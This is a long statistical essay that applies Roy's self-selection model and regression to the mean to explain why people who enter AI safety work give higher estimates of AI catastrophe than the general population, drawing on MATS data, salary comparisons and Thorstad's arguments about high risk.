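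The selection correlation, r, measures how closely this total advantage tracks people's estimates. At r = 1, entry depends only on belief, and the model reduces to the strict entry threshold. At r = 0, entrants have the same average estimate as everyone else.

Let u be a person's advantage, in standard deviations above the population's average. If advantages and estimates are jointly normal, then

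estimate = μ + r × σ × u + remainder,

where the remainder averages zero whatever the value of u. Entrants are the people with u above some cut-off a, so their average u is the inverse Mills ratio, λ. Their remainders average out, which leaves

selection shift = r × σ × λ.

Hotz derives the same formula for the earnings of migrants. Entry narrows only the part of the estimate that moves with u, so the matching formula for the spread is

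variance inside the field = σ² × (1 − r² × λ(λ − a)).

If 1% of the illustrative population enters, then a = 2.326 and λ = 2.665. With r = 0.3, the shift is 0.3 × 1.5 × 2.665 = 1.20, and the field's mean is −2.94 + 1.20 = −1.74, or 15%. The other rows, also calculated for this reference, use the same steps.

| Selection correlation | Field's average | Standard deviation inside | Members with estimates below 5% |
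|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.50 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 1.44 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 1.32 | 6% |
| 1 | 74% | 0.47 | none |

If pay, aptitude and taste are unrelated to belief, r² is the share of the variation in people's advantage that comes from belief. That share is 25% when the correlation is 0.5 and 9% when it is 0.3. So belief can triple the field's average estimate even if it is a minor motive in most people's careers.

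Halving the correlation from 1 to 0.5 halves the shift but restores most of the spread, because the variance formula uses r squared. The strict threshold predicted far more agreement inside the field than the Summit poll found, and the weaker correlation answers that objection. If the attendees' answers follow a normal distribution, the range of the middle half implies a standard deviation of about 1.35. These results don't show whether one correlation can match both this spread and the gap between the two surveys.

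Some direct evidence on the correlation comes from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with AI safety mentors. Applicants for summer 2026 ranked a set of AI risks and received a score for how closely their order matched a reference order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors shortlisted 3.8% of the lowest-scoring fifth of applicants and 15.1% of the highest-scoring fifth. The correlation between the score and being shortlisted was 0.139.

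The figure of 0.139 compares scores with a yes-or-no outcome, whereas a selection correlation compares them with an underlying inclination. The conversion, worked out for this report, multiplies the figure by √(q(1 − q))/φ(a), where q is the share of applicants whom mentors shortlisted, about 8.6%. The result is 0.139 × 0.280/0.157 ≈ 0.25.

This correlation measures how the programme selected among applicants, on top of any selection in who applied. Most of it arose before mentors saw the applications, because low scorers were less likely to reach that stage. The scores measure how people rank risks rather than how probable they think extinction is, and a high score may partly reflect knowledge of the field.

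Selection into safety work also depends on aptitude. According to a comment on *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, the acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, while measures of technical ability rose. Among applicants, this drop raises the inverse Mills ratio from about 1.10 to 2.13. If the programme began to weigh ability more heavily, the selection correlation should have fallen, but it would have had to fall by about half to keep the shift in average belief from growing.

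### Positive and negative selection

Borjas (1987), in *Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants*, applied Roy's model to migration. Hotz's notes set out three cases, assuming that average pay is about the same in both countries:

- If the destination has more unequal pay and both countries value similar skills, the most skilled people move, because they gain most from the inequality. Borjas's term for this is positive selection.
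- If the destination has more equal pay, the least skilled people move, because it protects them from very low wages. This is negative selection.
- If the two countries value very different skills, people who earned little at home can move and earn more than the average in the new country. Hotz calls this refugee sorting.

Positive selection does occur. *Self-Selection of Emigrants* (2018) used records covering the full Danish population and found that emigrants had earned more before leaving than people who stayed.

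AI safety looks more like the destination with equal pay. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that annual pay for AI researchers runs from about $50,000 for a postdoc to over $30 million for the most sought-after people at leading companies. The range is much narrower at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do autonomously. Its job advertisement for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates. If pay were all that mattered, safety work would mostly attract people whose skills earn relatively little elsewhere. Heckman's lecture notes show that people in such a sector can even be below average at its work, because anyone good at it is better paid elsewhere.

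This kind of selection acts on earning power, so it changes the field's average estimate of AI risk only if earning power and risk estimates are correlated, which they might be. The people who best understand the newest systems may be both the most worried about them and the most valuable to the companies building them. In that case, their high risk estimates would draw them towards safety work while high salary offers would draw them away.

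Suppose pay, aptitude and taste together vary twice as much as the importance term, and let c be their correlation with the estimate. The selection correlation is then (1 + 2c)/√(5 + 4c). With 1% entering, the results (calculated for this reference) are:

| c | Selection correlation | Field's average |
|---|---|---|
| +0.25 | 0.61 | 38% |
| 0 | 0.45 | 24% |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 13% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 5% |
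| −0.7 | −0.27 | 1.8% |

In the last row, people in the field are less worried on average than the population, even though raising any one person's estimate would still make that person more likely to join. This result requires strong enough outside offers, but it doesn't require anyone to avoid the field because they are worried.

A correlation more negative than −0.5 seems unlikely, and in the surveys, safety researchers give higher estimates of AI risk than other researchers do. A weaker negative correlation could still hide part of the effect of belief. The correlation could also be positive, for example if people who find arguments about future machines persuasive also enjoy working on them.

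### What higher pay does

Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* that Meta offered one AI researcher a package of $250 million over four years, and suggest that experts on modest salaries may reconsider their careers. Safety organisations have to compete with the same companies for staff. In 2024 or earlier, METR advertised a salary range of $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers. Its newer range starts $70,000 higher, at $250,000, though the jobs may not be equivalent. METR now describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs.

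A flat rise for everyone brings in people who are less worried, just as a lower threshold did in the basic model. Suppose r is 0.5 and the rise expands the field from 1% of the population to 5%. The inverse Mills ratio falls from 2.665 to 2.063, and the field's average drops from 28% to 20% because the newcomers average 18%.

But funders may pay for a fixed number of jobs. If the same rise makes 5% of the population want jobs that only 1% can have, employers decide who gets them. If they choose without regard to belief, the field's average estimate is again 20%. If they take the applicants with the highest estimates, it is about 61%. (These figures were also calculated for this reference.) Higher pay therefore makes the field's average depend more on what employers look for, which could be technical skill or agreement about the risks.

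Unlike a flat pay rise, matching each person's outside offer removes pay from the comparison between careers. In the earlier case, where c is 0 and r is 0.45, if the pay gap accounts for a little over half of the variance that doesn't come from belief, removing that gap raises r to 0.60. Differences in belief would then explain more of who joins, so the average belief in a field that still takes 1% of the population would be 37% instead of 24%.

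So low pay is an unreliable way to select believers, because it also selects people who have savings, have no better offer or don't mind being poor. Members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, have argued about this for years. One commenter on *The dangers of high salaries within EA organisations* recommends assessing candidates' motives directly, because willingness to take a lower salary is a poor guide to them. A commenter on *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* accepts that generous pay attracts some less committed people, but thinks organisations lose more by paying typical nonprofit salaries.

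There is little evidence on what safety researchers want from a job. In a survey of MATS alumni with a 46% response rate, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 training programmes, calls this possibly the most significant finding in the MATS report, because people willing to work unpaid would probably have entered the field anyway. The other 70% weren't necessarily less worried about AI, since some presumably needed the income.

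### Laboratories that employ both kinds of researcher

Many safety researchers work for companies that also do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. One is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. More than 200 people have gone through Anthropic's safety research fellowship since early 2025.

If such a company pays both kinds of researcher alike, an employee choosing between teams can ignore pay. As with matched offers, belief then explains more of the choice. Suppose the company's staff are at first a representative sample of the illustrative population, and a tenth of them choose safety. With r at 0.60, the average belief is 20% on the safety team and 4.2% among everyone else. With r at 0.45, the safety team's average would be 15%. Two teams at one company could therefore disagree more than two separate organisations of the same relative sizes.

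The staff are unlikely to be a fair sample, though. Some people with high estimates refuse to work for a company that builds the technology they fear, while others join because they hope to influence it. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives doing good as the main reason for its author's move from a philanthropic funder to the company. Job titles can also be a poor guide to belief. *MATS alumni impact analysis* lists a few alumni of the safety fellowship who went on to capabilities work, including one on Anthropic's pretraining team, which trains new models from scratch. If worried people take such jobs, comparing people by job title makes the two groups look more alike than comparing them by motive would.

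People with low estimates may also prefer capabilities work, because building something is easier to enjoy if you think it is safe. If capabilities work attracts 10% of the population with a selection correlation of −0.3, the group's shift is −0.3 × 1.5 × 1.755 = −0.79, and its average is 2.3%. If safety work attracts 1% with a correlation of 0.5, its shift is +2.00 and its average is 28%. The gap between the two groups is then 2.79, about 40% larger than the gap between safety researchers and the population.

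Anyone who polls a laboratory's engineers to learn what unselected experts think would therefore overestimate how far selection has shifted the safety field's average belief. The 2023 survey of machine learning authors should be less biased in this way because it wasn't limited to company engineers.

### Why careers and beliefs cannot identify the model

Economists say that data identify a model if no other version of the model would produce the same data. A survey of safety researchers fails this test badly. Suppose the field is 1% of the population, and its members' estimates have a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 1.32. All four of these populations, calculated for this reference by running the two formulas backwards, would produce it:

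| Selection correlation | Population's average | Population's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 1.32 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 1.77 |

In principle, assuming a normal distribution makes it possible to estimate the selection effect from the shape of the estimates inside the field, which selection makes slightly lopsided. French and Taber include a formula for this skewness among the equations that identify Roy's model when skills are jointly normal. But at a correlation of 0.5 the skewness is only about 0.009, compared with zero for a symmetrical distribution. Its sampling error is about √(6/n) for n people, so telling it apart from zero would take a survey of roughly 300,000 safety researchers who didn't round their answers.

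Surveying people outside the field helps far more, because it measures the population's average directly. But people answer after years in their jobs, and nobody can observe what a safety researcher would now believe after a different career, just as economists can't observe what a fisherman would have earned as a hunter. If the field averages 28% and the population 5%, the gap of 2.00 in log-odds could come entirely from selection with r = 0.5. It could equally come from safety work raising its members' estimates by 2.00 after they join, or half from each.

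*The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* (Honore and Heckman, 1990) proved a general version of this difficulty. As French and Taber explain it, without the assumption of normality, wages and job choices alone can never distinguish the true model from one in which people's skills at the two jobs are unrelated, even if everyone takes the job that pays more. *Note on Identification* (Heckman, 2023) adds that one argument for recovering the link between the two skills under normality fails if people also face a cost that the researcher can't observe. A taste for safety work enters the model in the same way as that cost, but with the opposite sign.

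The hidden terms matter for predictions. A selection correlation of 0.45 could mean that belief in AI risk draws people into the field, or that belief has no influence and people with high risk estimates happen to enjoy the work more. A survey would look the same in both cases. But if a persuasive book then doubled the odds everyone assigns to catastrophe, the field would grow in the first case and stay the same size in the second.

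To separate these explanations, researchers need something that changes who enters a field without directly changing what people believe. French and Taber's example is the price of rabbits, which affects what hunters earn but not what fishermen earn. A sudden increase in fellowship places might serve the same purpose for AI safety. The audit of training programmes suggests comparing the later careers of applicants who narrowly got in with those of applicants who narrowly missed. If a programme also asked both groups for their risk estimates a year later, the difference would show how much taking part had changed those estimates. None of the 17 programmes had published any comparison group.

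Even a good comparison of this sort would mainly measure the effect of joining for people near the cut-off. French and Taber show that estimating the whole population's average from entrants alone, without assuming a particular distribution, requires conditions under which almost everyone enters, so that selection disappears. No one has observed such conditions in a field that takes a small fraction of the people who could join it. Heckman's correction, the standard statistical method, avoids this requirement only by assuming more about the distribution's shape. Another approach is to calculate a range of possible answers, as *Sharp Bounds in the Binary Roy Model* does for choices with yes-or-no outcomes.

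## When very high estimates deter entry

In the career model, each extra unit of log-odds makes safety work more attractive by the same amount. This assumption may be wrong at the top of the scale, where someone who puts the risk at 99.9% could reasonably decide that nothing will help and do something else with the time left.

Someone who chooses a career for its effects needs to know how much the work would change the probability of catastrophe. Thornley (2026) argues that a disaster can be very likely while any one person's chance of averting it is minute. A high risk therefore doesn't show, as some people claim, that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to justify a real sacrifice. Thornley still thinks one person's chance of averting an AI disaster is large enough to matter.

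### What the same effort achieves at different estimates

Suppose a person's work lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by a small fixed amount, δ. If the probability of catastrophe is p, the work reduces it by about δ × p(1 − p), because p(1 − p) is the slope of the curve that converts log-odds to probability. The reduction is largest when p is 50% and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 100%. The table, calculated for this reference, also shows the effect of a much larger effort that halves the odds.

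| Starting estimate | p(1 − p) | Estimate after the odds halve | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 2.6% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 11.1% | 8.9 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 98.0% | 1.0 |

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* gives an extreme example in a dialogue about a company building insecure trading drones. A security expert puts the odds of failure at 1,000,000 to 1 and guesses that good advice could improve them to 200,000 to 1. That would make success five times as likely, but the chance would still round to 0.0%. A project with a 15% chance of success would be worth the trouble, and the same fivefold improvement in its odds would raise that chance to about 47%.

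A fixed shift in log-odds is an assumption that would hold exactly if safety research had to reach some unknown standard, people's uncertainty about the shortfall followed a logistic curve, and each researcher added a fixed amount of quality. It could be badly wrong if success depended on one crucial idea.

The curve is symmetrical, so the same work has the same effect when the risk is 10% as when it is 90%. Anyone who thinks a 10% risk justifies a career in safety can't dismiss the work as futile at 90% unless they also think the work is less effective when the risk is higher.

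### A field cut off at both ends

If people join whenever p(1 − p) exceeds some threshold, the limits are also symmetrical, so a lower limit of 20% implies an upper limit of 80%. A modest sense of duty raises the upper limit. Suppose the appeal of the work is A × p(1 − p) + D × p, where the second term represents an obligation to respond to danger whatever the chance of success. If D is a tenth of A, the appeal is 0.18A at both 20% and 90%, so with a threshold of 0.18A, people whose estimates fall between 20% and 90% join.

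The one-sided formula for the field's mean needs only a small change. With a second cut-off, b, the curve drops from φ(a) to φ(b) instead of to zero, and the share entering is Φ(b) − Φ(a), so

field mean = μ + σ × (φ(a) − φ(b)) / (Φ(b) − Φ(a)).

In the illustrative population, 20% lies 1.04 standard deviations above the mean and 90% lies 3.43 above it. The calculation, made for this reference, is:

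- The heights of the curve are 0.2326 and 0.0011, and 14.9% of the population lies between the limits.
- The fraction is (0.2326 − 0.0011)/0.1492 = 1.552, which gives a shift of 2.33 and a field average of 35%.
- Without the upper limit, the fraction is 1.556 and the average is still 35%.

The upper limit hardly matters because it excludes only about one would-be entrant in 500. If the standard deviation is instead 2.4, which would match the 2023 survey, the limits are 0.65 and 2.14 standard deviations above the mean. The upper limit then excludes 6% of would-be entrants. Those excluded have an average estimate of 96%, and their absence lowers the field's average from 52% to 47%.

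| Upper limit | Field's average, standard deviation 1.5 | Field's average, standard deviation 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 52% |
| 90% | 35% | 47% |
| 80% | 34% | 42% |

Deterring people with very high estimates matters only if there are many of them. There could be many if opinions vary widely or if the population is more worried overall. If the population averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 1.5, the 90% limit would lower the field's average from 62% to 56%.

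With limits of 20% and 80%, selection pulls the field's average towards 50%. This raises the average when the population's is 5%. But if the population averaged 90%, the field would average about 62%, because most of the people who stayed out would have given up. People in the field would then seem complacent compared with everybody else.

### Beliefs about what can be done

The p(1 − p) model assumes that a person's estimate of the risk, p, determines their view of tractability, the share of the risk that their work could remove. In the model, their work lowers the probability by p × δ(1 − p), so tractability is δ(1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises. But two people who both put the risk at 80% can disagree about tractability if one thinks the technical problem is hopeless and the other thinks a treaty would remove most of the risk.

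In a more flexible model, each person has a separate belief, t, about tractability and joins if p × t exceeds a fixed threshold. The next table, calculated for this reference, shows the share of people at each estimate who would join. In each version, ln t has a standard deviation of 1 among people with the same estimate, and the threshold is set so that half of those with an estimate of 50% join.

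| Estimate | t unrelated to the estimate | t centred on δ(1 − p) | ln t has a correlation of −0.6 with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 20% | 18% | 33% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 72% | 15% | 30% |
| 99% | 75% | 0.1% | 5% |

If tractability is unrelated to the estimate, very worried people are the most likely to join, although the effect levels off because p can at most double between 50% and 100%. If the two are negatively correlated, the share joining again peaks at an intermediate estimate. When t is typically inversely proportional to the odds raised to a power g, between 0 and 1, the peak is at an estimate of 1 − g. The last column uses g = 0.5, which puts the peak at 50%. With g = 0.1, the peak is at 90%, and the share joining falls only among people with estimates above that.

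These rules also change the field's average in a population with few extreme pessimists. In the unrelated version, 7.6% of the illustrative population joins. If the bar in the other two rises until about as many people join, numerical integration gives field averages of 30%, 23% and 15%, in the order of the columns. Most of this difference comes from people well below 50%. When worried people also think the problem is harder, someone who puts the risk at 40% is only slightly keener to join than someone who puts it at 10%, so selection by belief is weaker.

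The correlation could also be positive. People who have studied the problem may have higher estimates and also know of more promising projects than people who have barely considered it. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation among people choosing careers, so any claim about its sign is a guess.

### When a dangerous world makes safety work less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that believing in high existential risk can weaken the case for reducing it. The future is worth protecting because it might be very long, but it probably won't be if the risk is high in every century.

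Thorstad starts from a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which each century of human life has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if the risk is 20% and 999v if it is 0.1%.

If someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything expected after it. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on r, so halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% one. If the effort instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, d, the gain is d × v/r, which is a hundred times smaller at a risk of 20% than at 0.2%.

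A fixed shift in log-odds falls between these two cases. In a calculation made for this reference, a shift of δ changes the risk by δr(1 − r), and multiplying by v/r gives δ(1 − r)v. Unlike p(1 − p), which rises before it falls, this value only falls as r increases, so a higher risk estimate always makes the work less attractive.

Thorstad tries several changes that might preserve the usual view. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing risk becomes more valuable, but high risk then weakens the case for reducing it even more. When the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

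The change that helps most is to assume a "time of perils", in which risk stays high for N centuries and then drops to a very low level for good. The main part of the gain is then

f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × value of a safe future.

With a risk of 20% per century during the perils and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the perils last two centuries, 2.8 if they last ten and 0.1 if they last fifty. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend with one who faces it for a year. The person facing it for a weekend has a 64% chance of surviving and should take great care. The person facing it for a year will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and might as well enjoy the time.

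The formula links Thorstad's argument to the entry rule. A fixed shift δ in log-odds cuts the risk r by a fraction δ(1 − r). If the danger lasts N centuries, the gain is therefore proportional to r(1 − r)^N, which peaks at r = 1/(N + 1). For one century, this is the familiar curve that peaks at 50%. The peak moves to 33% for two centuries and 9% for ten. People who expect a long run of dangers should therefore lose interest in safety work at much lower estimates than people who expect a single crisis.

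Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that high risk lasts. Matthew Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* distinguishes state risks, such as nuclear war, which continue for as long as the weapons exist, from transition risks, which people face once. Superintelligent AI may be a transition risk, since people who survive its arrival might face little further danger from it. Thorstad's paper explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils.

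If AI is a one-off risk with probability p, and all other dangers together have a constant risk q per century, the gain from safety work is δp(1 − p) × v(1 − q)/q. This gain again peaks at p = 50%, and Thorstad's argument applies only to q. Someone who puts AI risk at 50% has about 250 times as much reason to work on AI safety if they put the other risks at 0.1% per century than if they put them at 20%.

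Other replies average over uncertainty about future risk. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman's view that risk will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, because of technologies such as cheap detection of pathogens. Rendall thinks even a 5% or 10% chance of lasting safety is enough. If safety means a risk of 0.01% per century, a 5% chance contributes about 500 centuries of expected value, far more than the 4 expected under a constant 20% risk. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly objects that Thorstad's conclusion requires the chance of such safety to be almost zero. But when a reader asked why 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, Rendall answered that the figure was a subjective judgement.

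A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier forum version of Thorstad's paper, adds that risks in different centuries aren't independent. If humanity survives 79 centuries, the most likely reason is that the risk was lower than people feared, not that humanity was lucky 79 times. Assuming a constant average risk therefore understates the chance of a very long future.

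In a podcast transcript posted under Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Thorstad responds that each of these replies gives up some of the future's supposed value. Defenders can make any one of these concessions and keep their conclusion, but perhaps not all of them together. That is a fair warning about claims of astronomical value, though a career in AI safety may not depend on them. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be worthwhile for people alive today, and the constant-risk argument doesn't affect that benefit.

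### Why very worried people might join anyway

One commenter in the discussion started by Mathers notes that Thorstad's models imply almost the reverse of how people behave. Under the models, people with low estimates of risk should devote themselves to the long-term future, and people with high estimates should help those alive now. Yet many people working on AI risk are very pessimistic about solving the problem and haven't switched to funding malaria charities.

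The one-off view of AI risk explains part of this, but the value of even a small reduction in risk may explain more. Suppose a career lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.0001, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the risk is 50%, the career lowers it by 25 in a million, which saves about 200,000 lives in expectation in a population of 8 billion. If the risk is 99%, the career lowers it by about one in a million and saves about 8,000 lives in expectation. This is a 25th as many, but still more than most careers could save.

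By symmetry, though, the same 8,000 expected lives should also attract people who put the risk at 1%, yet most of them work on other things. Expected lives alone can't explain why the field draws heavily from people with high estimates and hardly at all from those with low ones.

A sense of duty could explain this. A researcher may feel obliged to try to prevent a likely catastrophe even if the attempt will probably fail, just as a doctor may stay with a patient who will almost certainly die. In the earlier formula, the appeal of safety work peaks at a risk estimate of 50% plus half of D/A. Once D is as large as A, appeal keeps rising up to an estimate of 100%, and the rule is again a single entry threshold.

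Some pessimists also measure success on a different scale. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, the view that humanity is very likely doomed and that the right aim is to maximise the log-odds of survival. On that scale, the same effort counts for as much at a 99% chance of doom as at 50%. Small safety projects rank the same in log-odds as in probability, because converting between the two multiplies each project's effect by the same factor, p(1 − p). Log-odds don't help someone compare safety work with curing malaria, because that comparison depends on the size of p(1 − p). The post's objection is that talk of dying with dignity is depressing and may not help people do their best work.

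The Summit poll, in which 15% of attendees answered 70% or more, gives a rough check on how many people stay out of the field because they think the work would be futile. In the population with a standard deviation of 2.4 and a lower limit of 20%, the share of the field at 70% or more would be 22% with no upper limit, 17% with an upper limit of 90% and 10% with an upper limit of 80%. Chance variation in a sample of 59 is about 5 percentage points, so the poll can't distinguish between these three cases. It also leaves out people who considered the field and gave up on it. A survey of those people would have to ask both how large they thought the risk was and how much they thought their work could change it.

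## How estimates should move after entry

The models so far cover people's estimates only up to the day they join the field. If people tend to join when their estimates are unusually high, part of that increase may be temporary, and their later estimates would be lower even if they learned nothing reassuring. This effect, called regression to the mean, yields one of the few predictions about self-selection that a survey could check.

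### Tall parents and their children

Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents. He scaled up the women's heights to match the men's and averaged each couple's heights. Children were typically two-thirds as far from the general average of 68¼ inches as their parents were, so parents 3 inches above average had children about 2 inches above it. Short parents' children were also closer to average than their parents, and Galton had earlier found the same pattern in seeds.

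If two measurements are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one will usually be less extreme on the other. Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, calls this a point about statistics rather than genetics. Galton thought very tall parents have children who are, on average, less tall than they are because children inherit partly from remote ancestors, who are average on the whole. But his own figures showed that the pattern also runs backwards in time, since very tall people have parents who are, on average, less tall than they are.

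Senn also simulates the blood pressure of 1,000 people, measured twice with no treatment in between. The two readings have a correlation of just under 0.8, and the population's average stays near 90 millimetres of mercury. At the first reading, 285 people are above the usual cut-off of 95. If a clinic called back only those 285, it would find that their average had fallen by more than 2 millimetres, which would look like an improvement. It would miss the people whose pressure was below 95 at the first reading and had since risen above it.

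### Lasting and passing differences

*Statistical traps*, a set of notes from a forecasting course, models a person's performance as skill plus luck. Skill carries over to the next round and luck doesn't. Estimates of AI risk can be split in the same way:

estimate = μ + lasting part + passing part,

where μ is the population's mean and both parts average zero. The lasting part might come from temperament, training or a general trust in abstract arguments. The passing part might come from last week's reading, a bad mood or a hasty choice between 20% and 30%. If the two parts are unrelated, the reliability of the estimates is

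R = variance of lasting part / (variance of lasting part + variance of passing part).

This ratio is the share of the spread in estimates that would persist if the same people were asked again on fresh evidence. Medical researchers call it the intra-class correlation, as *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* explains.

Now take someone whose estimate is d above the population's mean. If both parts are normally distributed, the lasting part accounts for R × d of that distance on average. On a fresh reassessment the lasting part is unchanged and the new passing part averages zero, so the expected estimate is μ + R × d. The average d among entrants is the selection shift, which gives

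expected fall = (1 − R) × selection shift.

With 5% of the illustrative population entering, the shift is 3.09. If the reliability is 0.7, the field's average is expected to fall by 0.3 × 3.09 = 0.93, from 0.15 to −0.78 in log-odds, or from 54% to 31%. The formula also fits Senn's simulation, where the 285 people start roughly 10 units above the population's mean and, with a reliability just under 0.8, should fall by about 2.

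A fresh reassessment means starting again and ignoring the old answer, which hardly anyone does. Most people add new evidence to what they already have. If they give the old and new assessments equal weight, half of the original passing part remains, and the estimate falls half as far as it would after a fresh reassessment. The table, calculated for this reference, shows both cases for a field that starts at 54%.

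| Reliability | Average on a fresh reassessment | Average if people combine old and new equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 46% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 35% |
| 0 | 5% | 20% |

If someone averages their original assessment with n fresh ones, their estimate falls by n/(n + 1) of the full amount. At a reliability of 0.7, the field's average therefore approaches 31% but never falls below it, however often members reassess. If the target value is 5%, that average is still far too high. The remaining errors are specific to each member rather than shared, but reassessing never removes them.

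The figure of 0.7 is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have published a reliability for estimates of AI risk. Measuring it would be simple, because it equals the correlation between two independent answers from the same people, but those people have to come from the whole population. Inside the selected field, the first answers vary so little that the correlation would be only about 0.34, according to a calculation made for this reference. The course notes give a similar example from football, where a test of ability predicts success poorly within one league because every player in it is about equally good.

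### What should happen to entrants

The model makes three predictions, here with 5% entering, a strict threshold and a reliability of 0.7:

- Entrants should fall relative to non-entrants measured over the same period. The expected difference between the two groups' changes is 0.98 log-odds.
- Entrants with the highest estimates at entry should fall furthest in log-odds. Someone who joined at 40% should average 24% on a fresh reassessment, a fall of 0.76, and someone who joined at 90% should average 66%, a fall of 1.54.
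- Non-entrants should rise slightly, by 0.05, which takes their average from 4.3% to 4.5%.

The second prediction is weak evidence on its own. The change is calculated from the starting value, so any noise in the first answer, even a typing error, makes the highest answers appear to fall most. The prediction also has to be checked in log-odds, because someone who joined at 99% should fall by 2.26 log-odds, more than anyone in the list, but by only eight percentage points.

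These are averages, and about one entrant in five should give a higher answer the second time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups, a study would need about 20 entrants and 20 non-entrants. If the selection correlation is 0.5 instead of 1, the shift and the fall are both half as large, and the study would need nearly 90 people in each group. (Both figures were calculated for this reference, using the usual 5% significance level.)

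Galton noticed that regression to the mean also works backwards in time, so the average estimate of people who enter AI safety should rise before entry as well as fall after it. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes the same pattern in patients who enrol in a study when their symptoms peak. Their average severity rises before enrolment and falls by the same amount afterwards, provided that their symptoms fluctuate as much as before. Entrants to AI safety would have averaged 31% a year before joining, 54% at entry, and 31% again on a fresh reassessment a year later. They might experience this as being persuaded and then calming down.

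A fall in entrants' estimates does not show that opinion as a whole is converging. In a population of 2,000 with 100 entrants, about 61 entrants would fall below the entry threshold of 38% on a fresh reassessment, but about 61 of the 1,900 non-entrants would rise above it, leaving the spread of opinion exactly as wide as before. The statistician Hotelling made the same objection to the book *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, warning readers not to conclude that firms tend to become mediocre.

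### What would hide the fall

The formula applies to the estimate that led someone to join, so researchers need to take the first measurement at about the time of application. If they first survey members a year after entry, the passing part of the estimate may already have changed, and a second survey would then detect little of the fall.

News can also hide the fall. Suppose an alarming discovery triples everyone's odds, as in the earlier example. Entrants then go from 54% to 58% on a fresh reassessment, so they seem more worried than when they joined. Non-entrants go from 4.3% to 12%. The difference between the two changes is still 0.98, which is why the prediction is about entrants relative to non-entrants.

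People who leave the field are often missing from the second measurement. If everyone whose fresh estimate is below 20% leaves and can't be reached, the second measurement misses about 30% of entrants. The average among those who remain falls from 56% to 45%, or by 0.44 log-odds, which is about half the true fall among all entrants.

Entrants may also anchor, which means staying close to a number they already have in mind. People in AI safety often have to state their estimates in public, and they remember them. An entrant who moves only a fifth of the way from the old estimate to the fresh one would go from 54% to about 49%. An observer couldn't distinguish this from weighing a great deal of old evidence against a little new evidence.

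Learning may raise estimates by as much as regression lowers them. What people learn in their first year would have to multiply their odds by about 2.5 to cancel a fall of 0.93. The Harvard event on AI risk shows that a persuasive case can readily move people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared the answers 89 people gave before and after a talk by the president of MIRI and a discussion that included counterarguments. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 29 people moved up while 6 moved down. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject before the event, 60% moved up and nobody moved down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

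Starting estimates didn't significantly predict who changed their answer, although the audience had chosen to attend and their high estimates might have been expected to regress. This is a weak test because the event lasted about an hour, so whatever mood or recent reading affected someone's first answer probably affected the second too. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of those who stayed may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

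### Choosing the right comparison

Non-entrants can show how far news has moved everyone's estimates, but comparing them with entrants is a poor way to measure how working in AI safety changes those estimates. Non-entrants start with lower estimates, which regress in the opposite direction from entrants' estimates. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent comparison group, regression to the mean is easy to mistake for the effect of a programme.

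The equivalent group here is people who had equally high estimates but stayed out, perhaps because of pay or family. If those reasons are unrelated to belief, this group's estimates should fall as far as the entrants' estimates. Any difference between the two groups at the second measurement would then come from joining, whether through learning, social pressure or motivated reasoning. The strict threshold model assumes that no such people exist, but the career model includes many.

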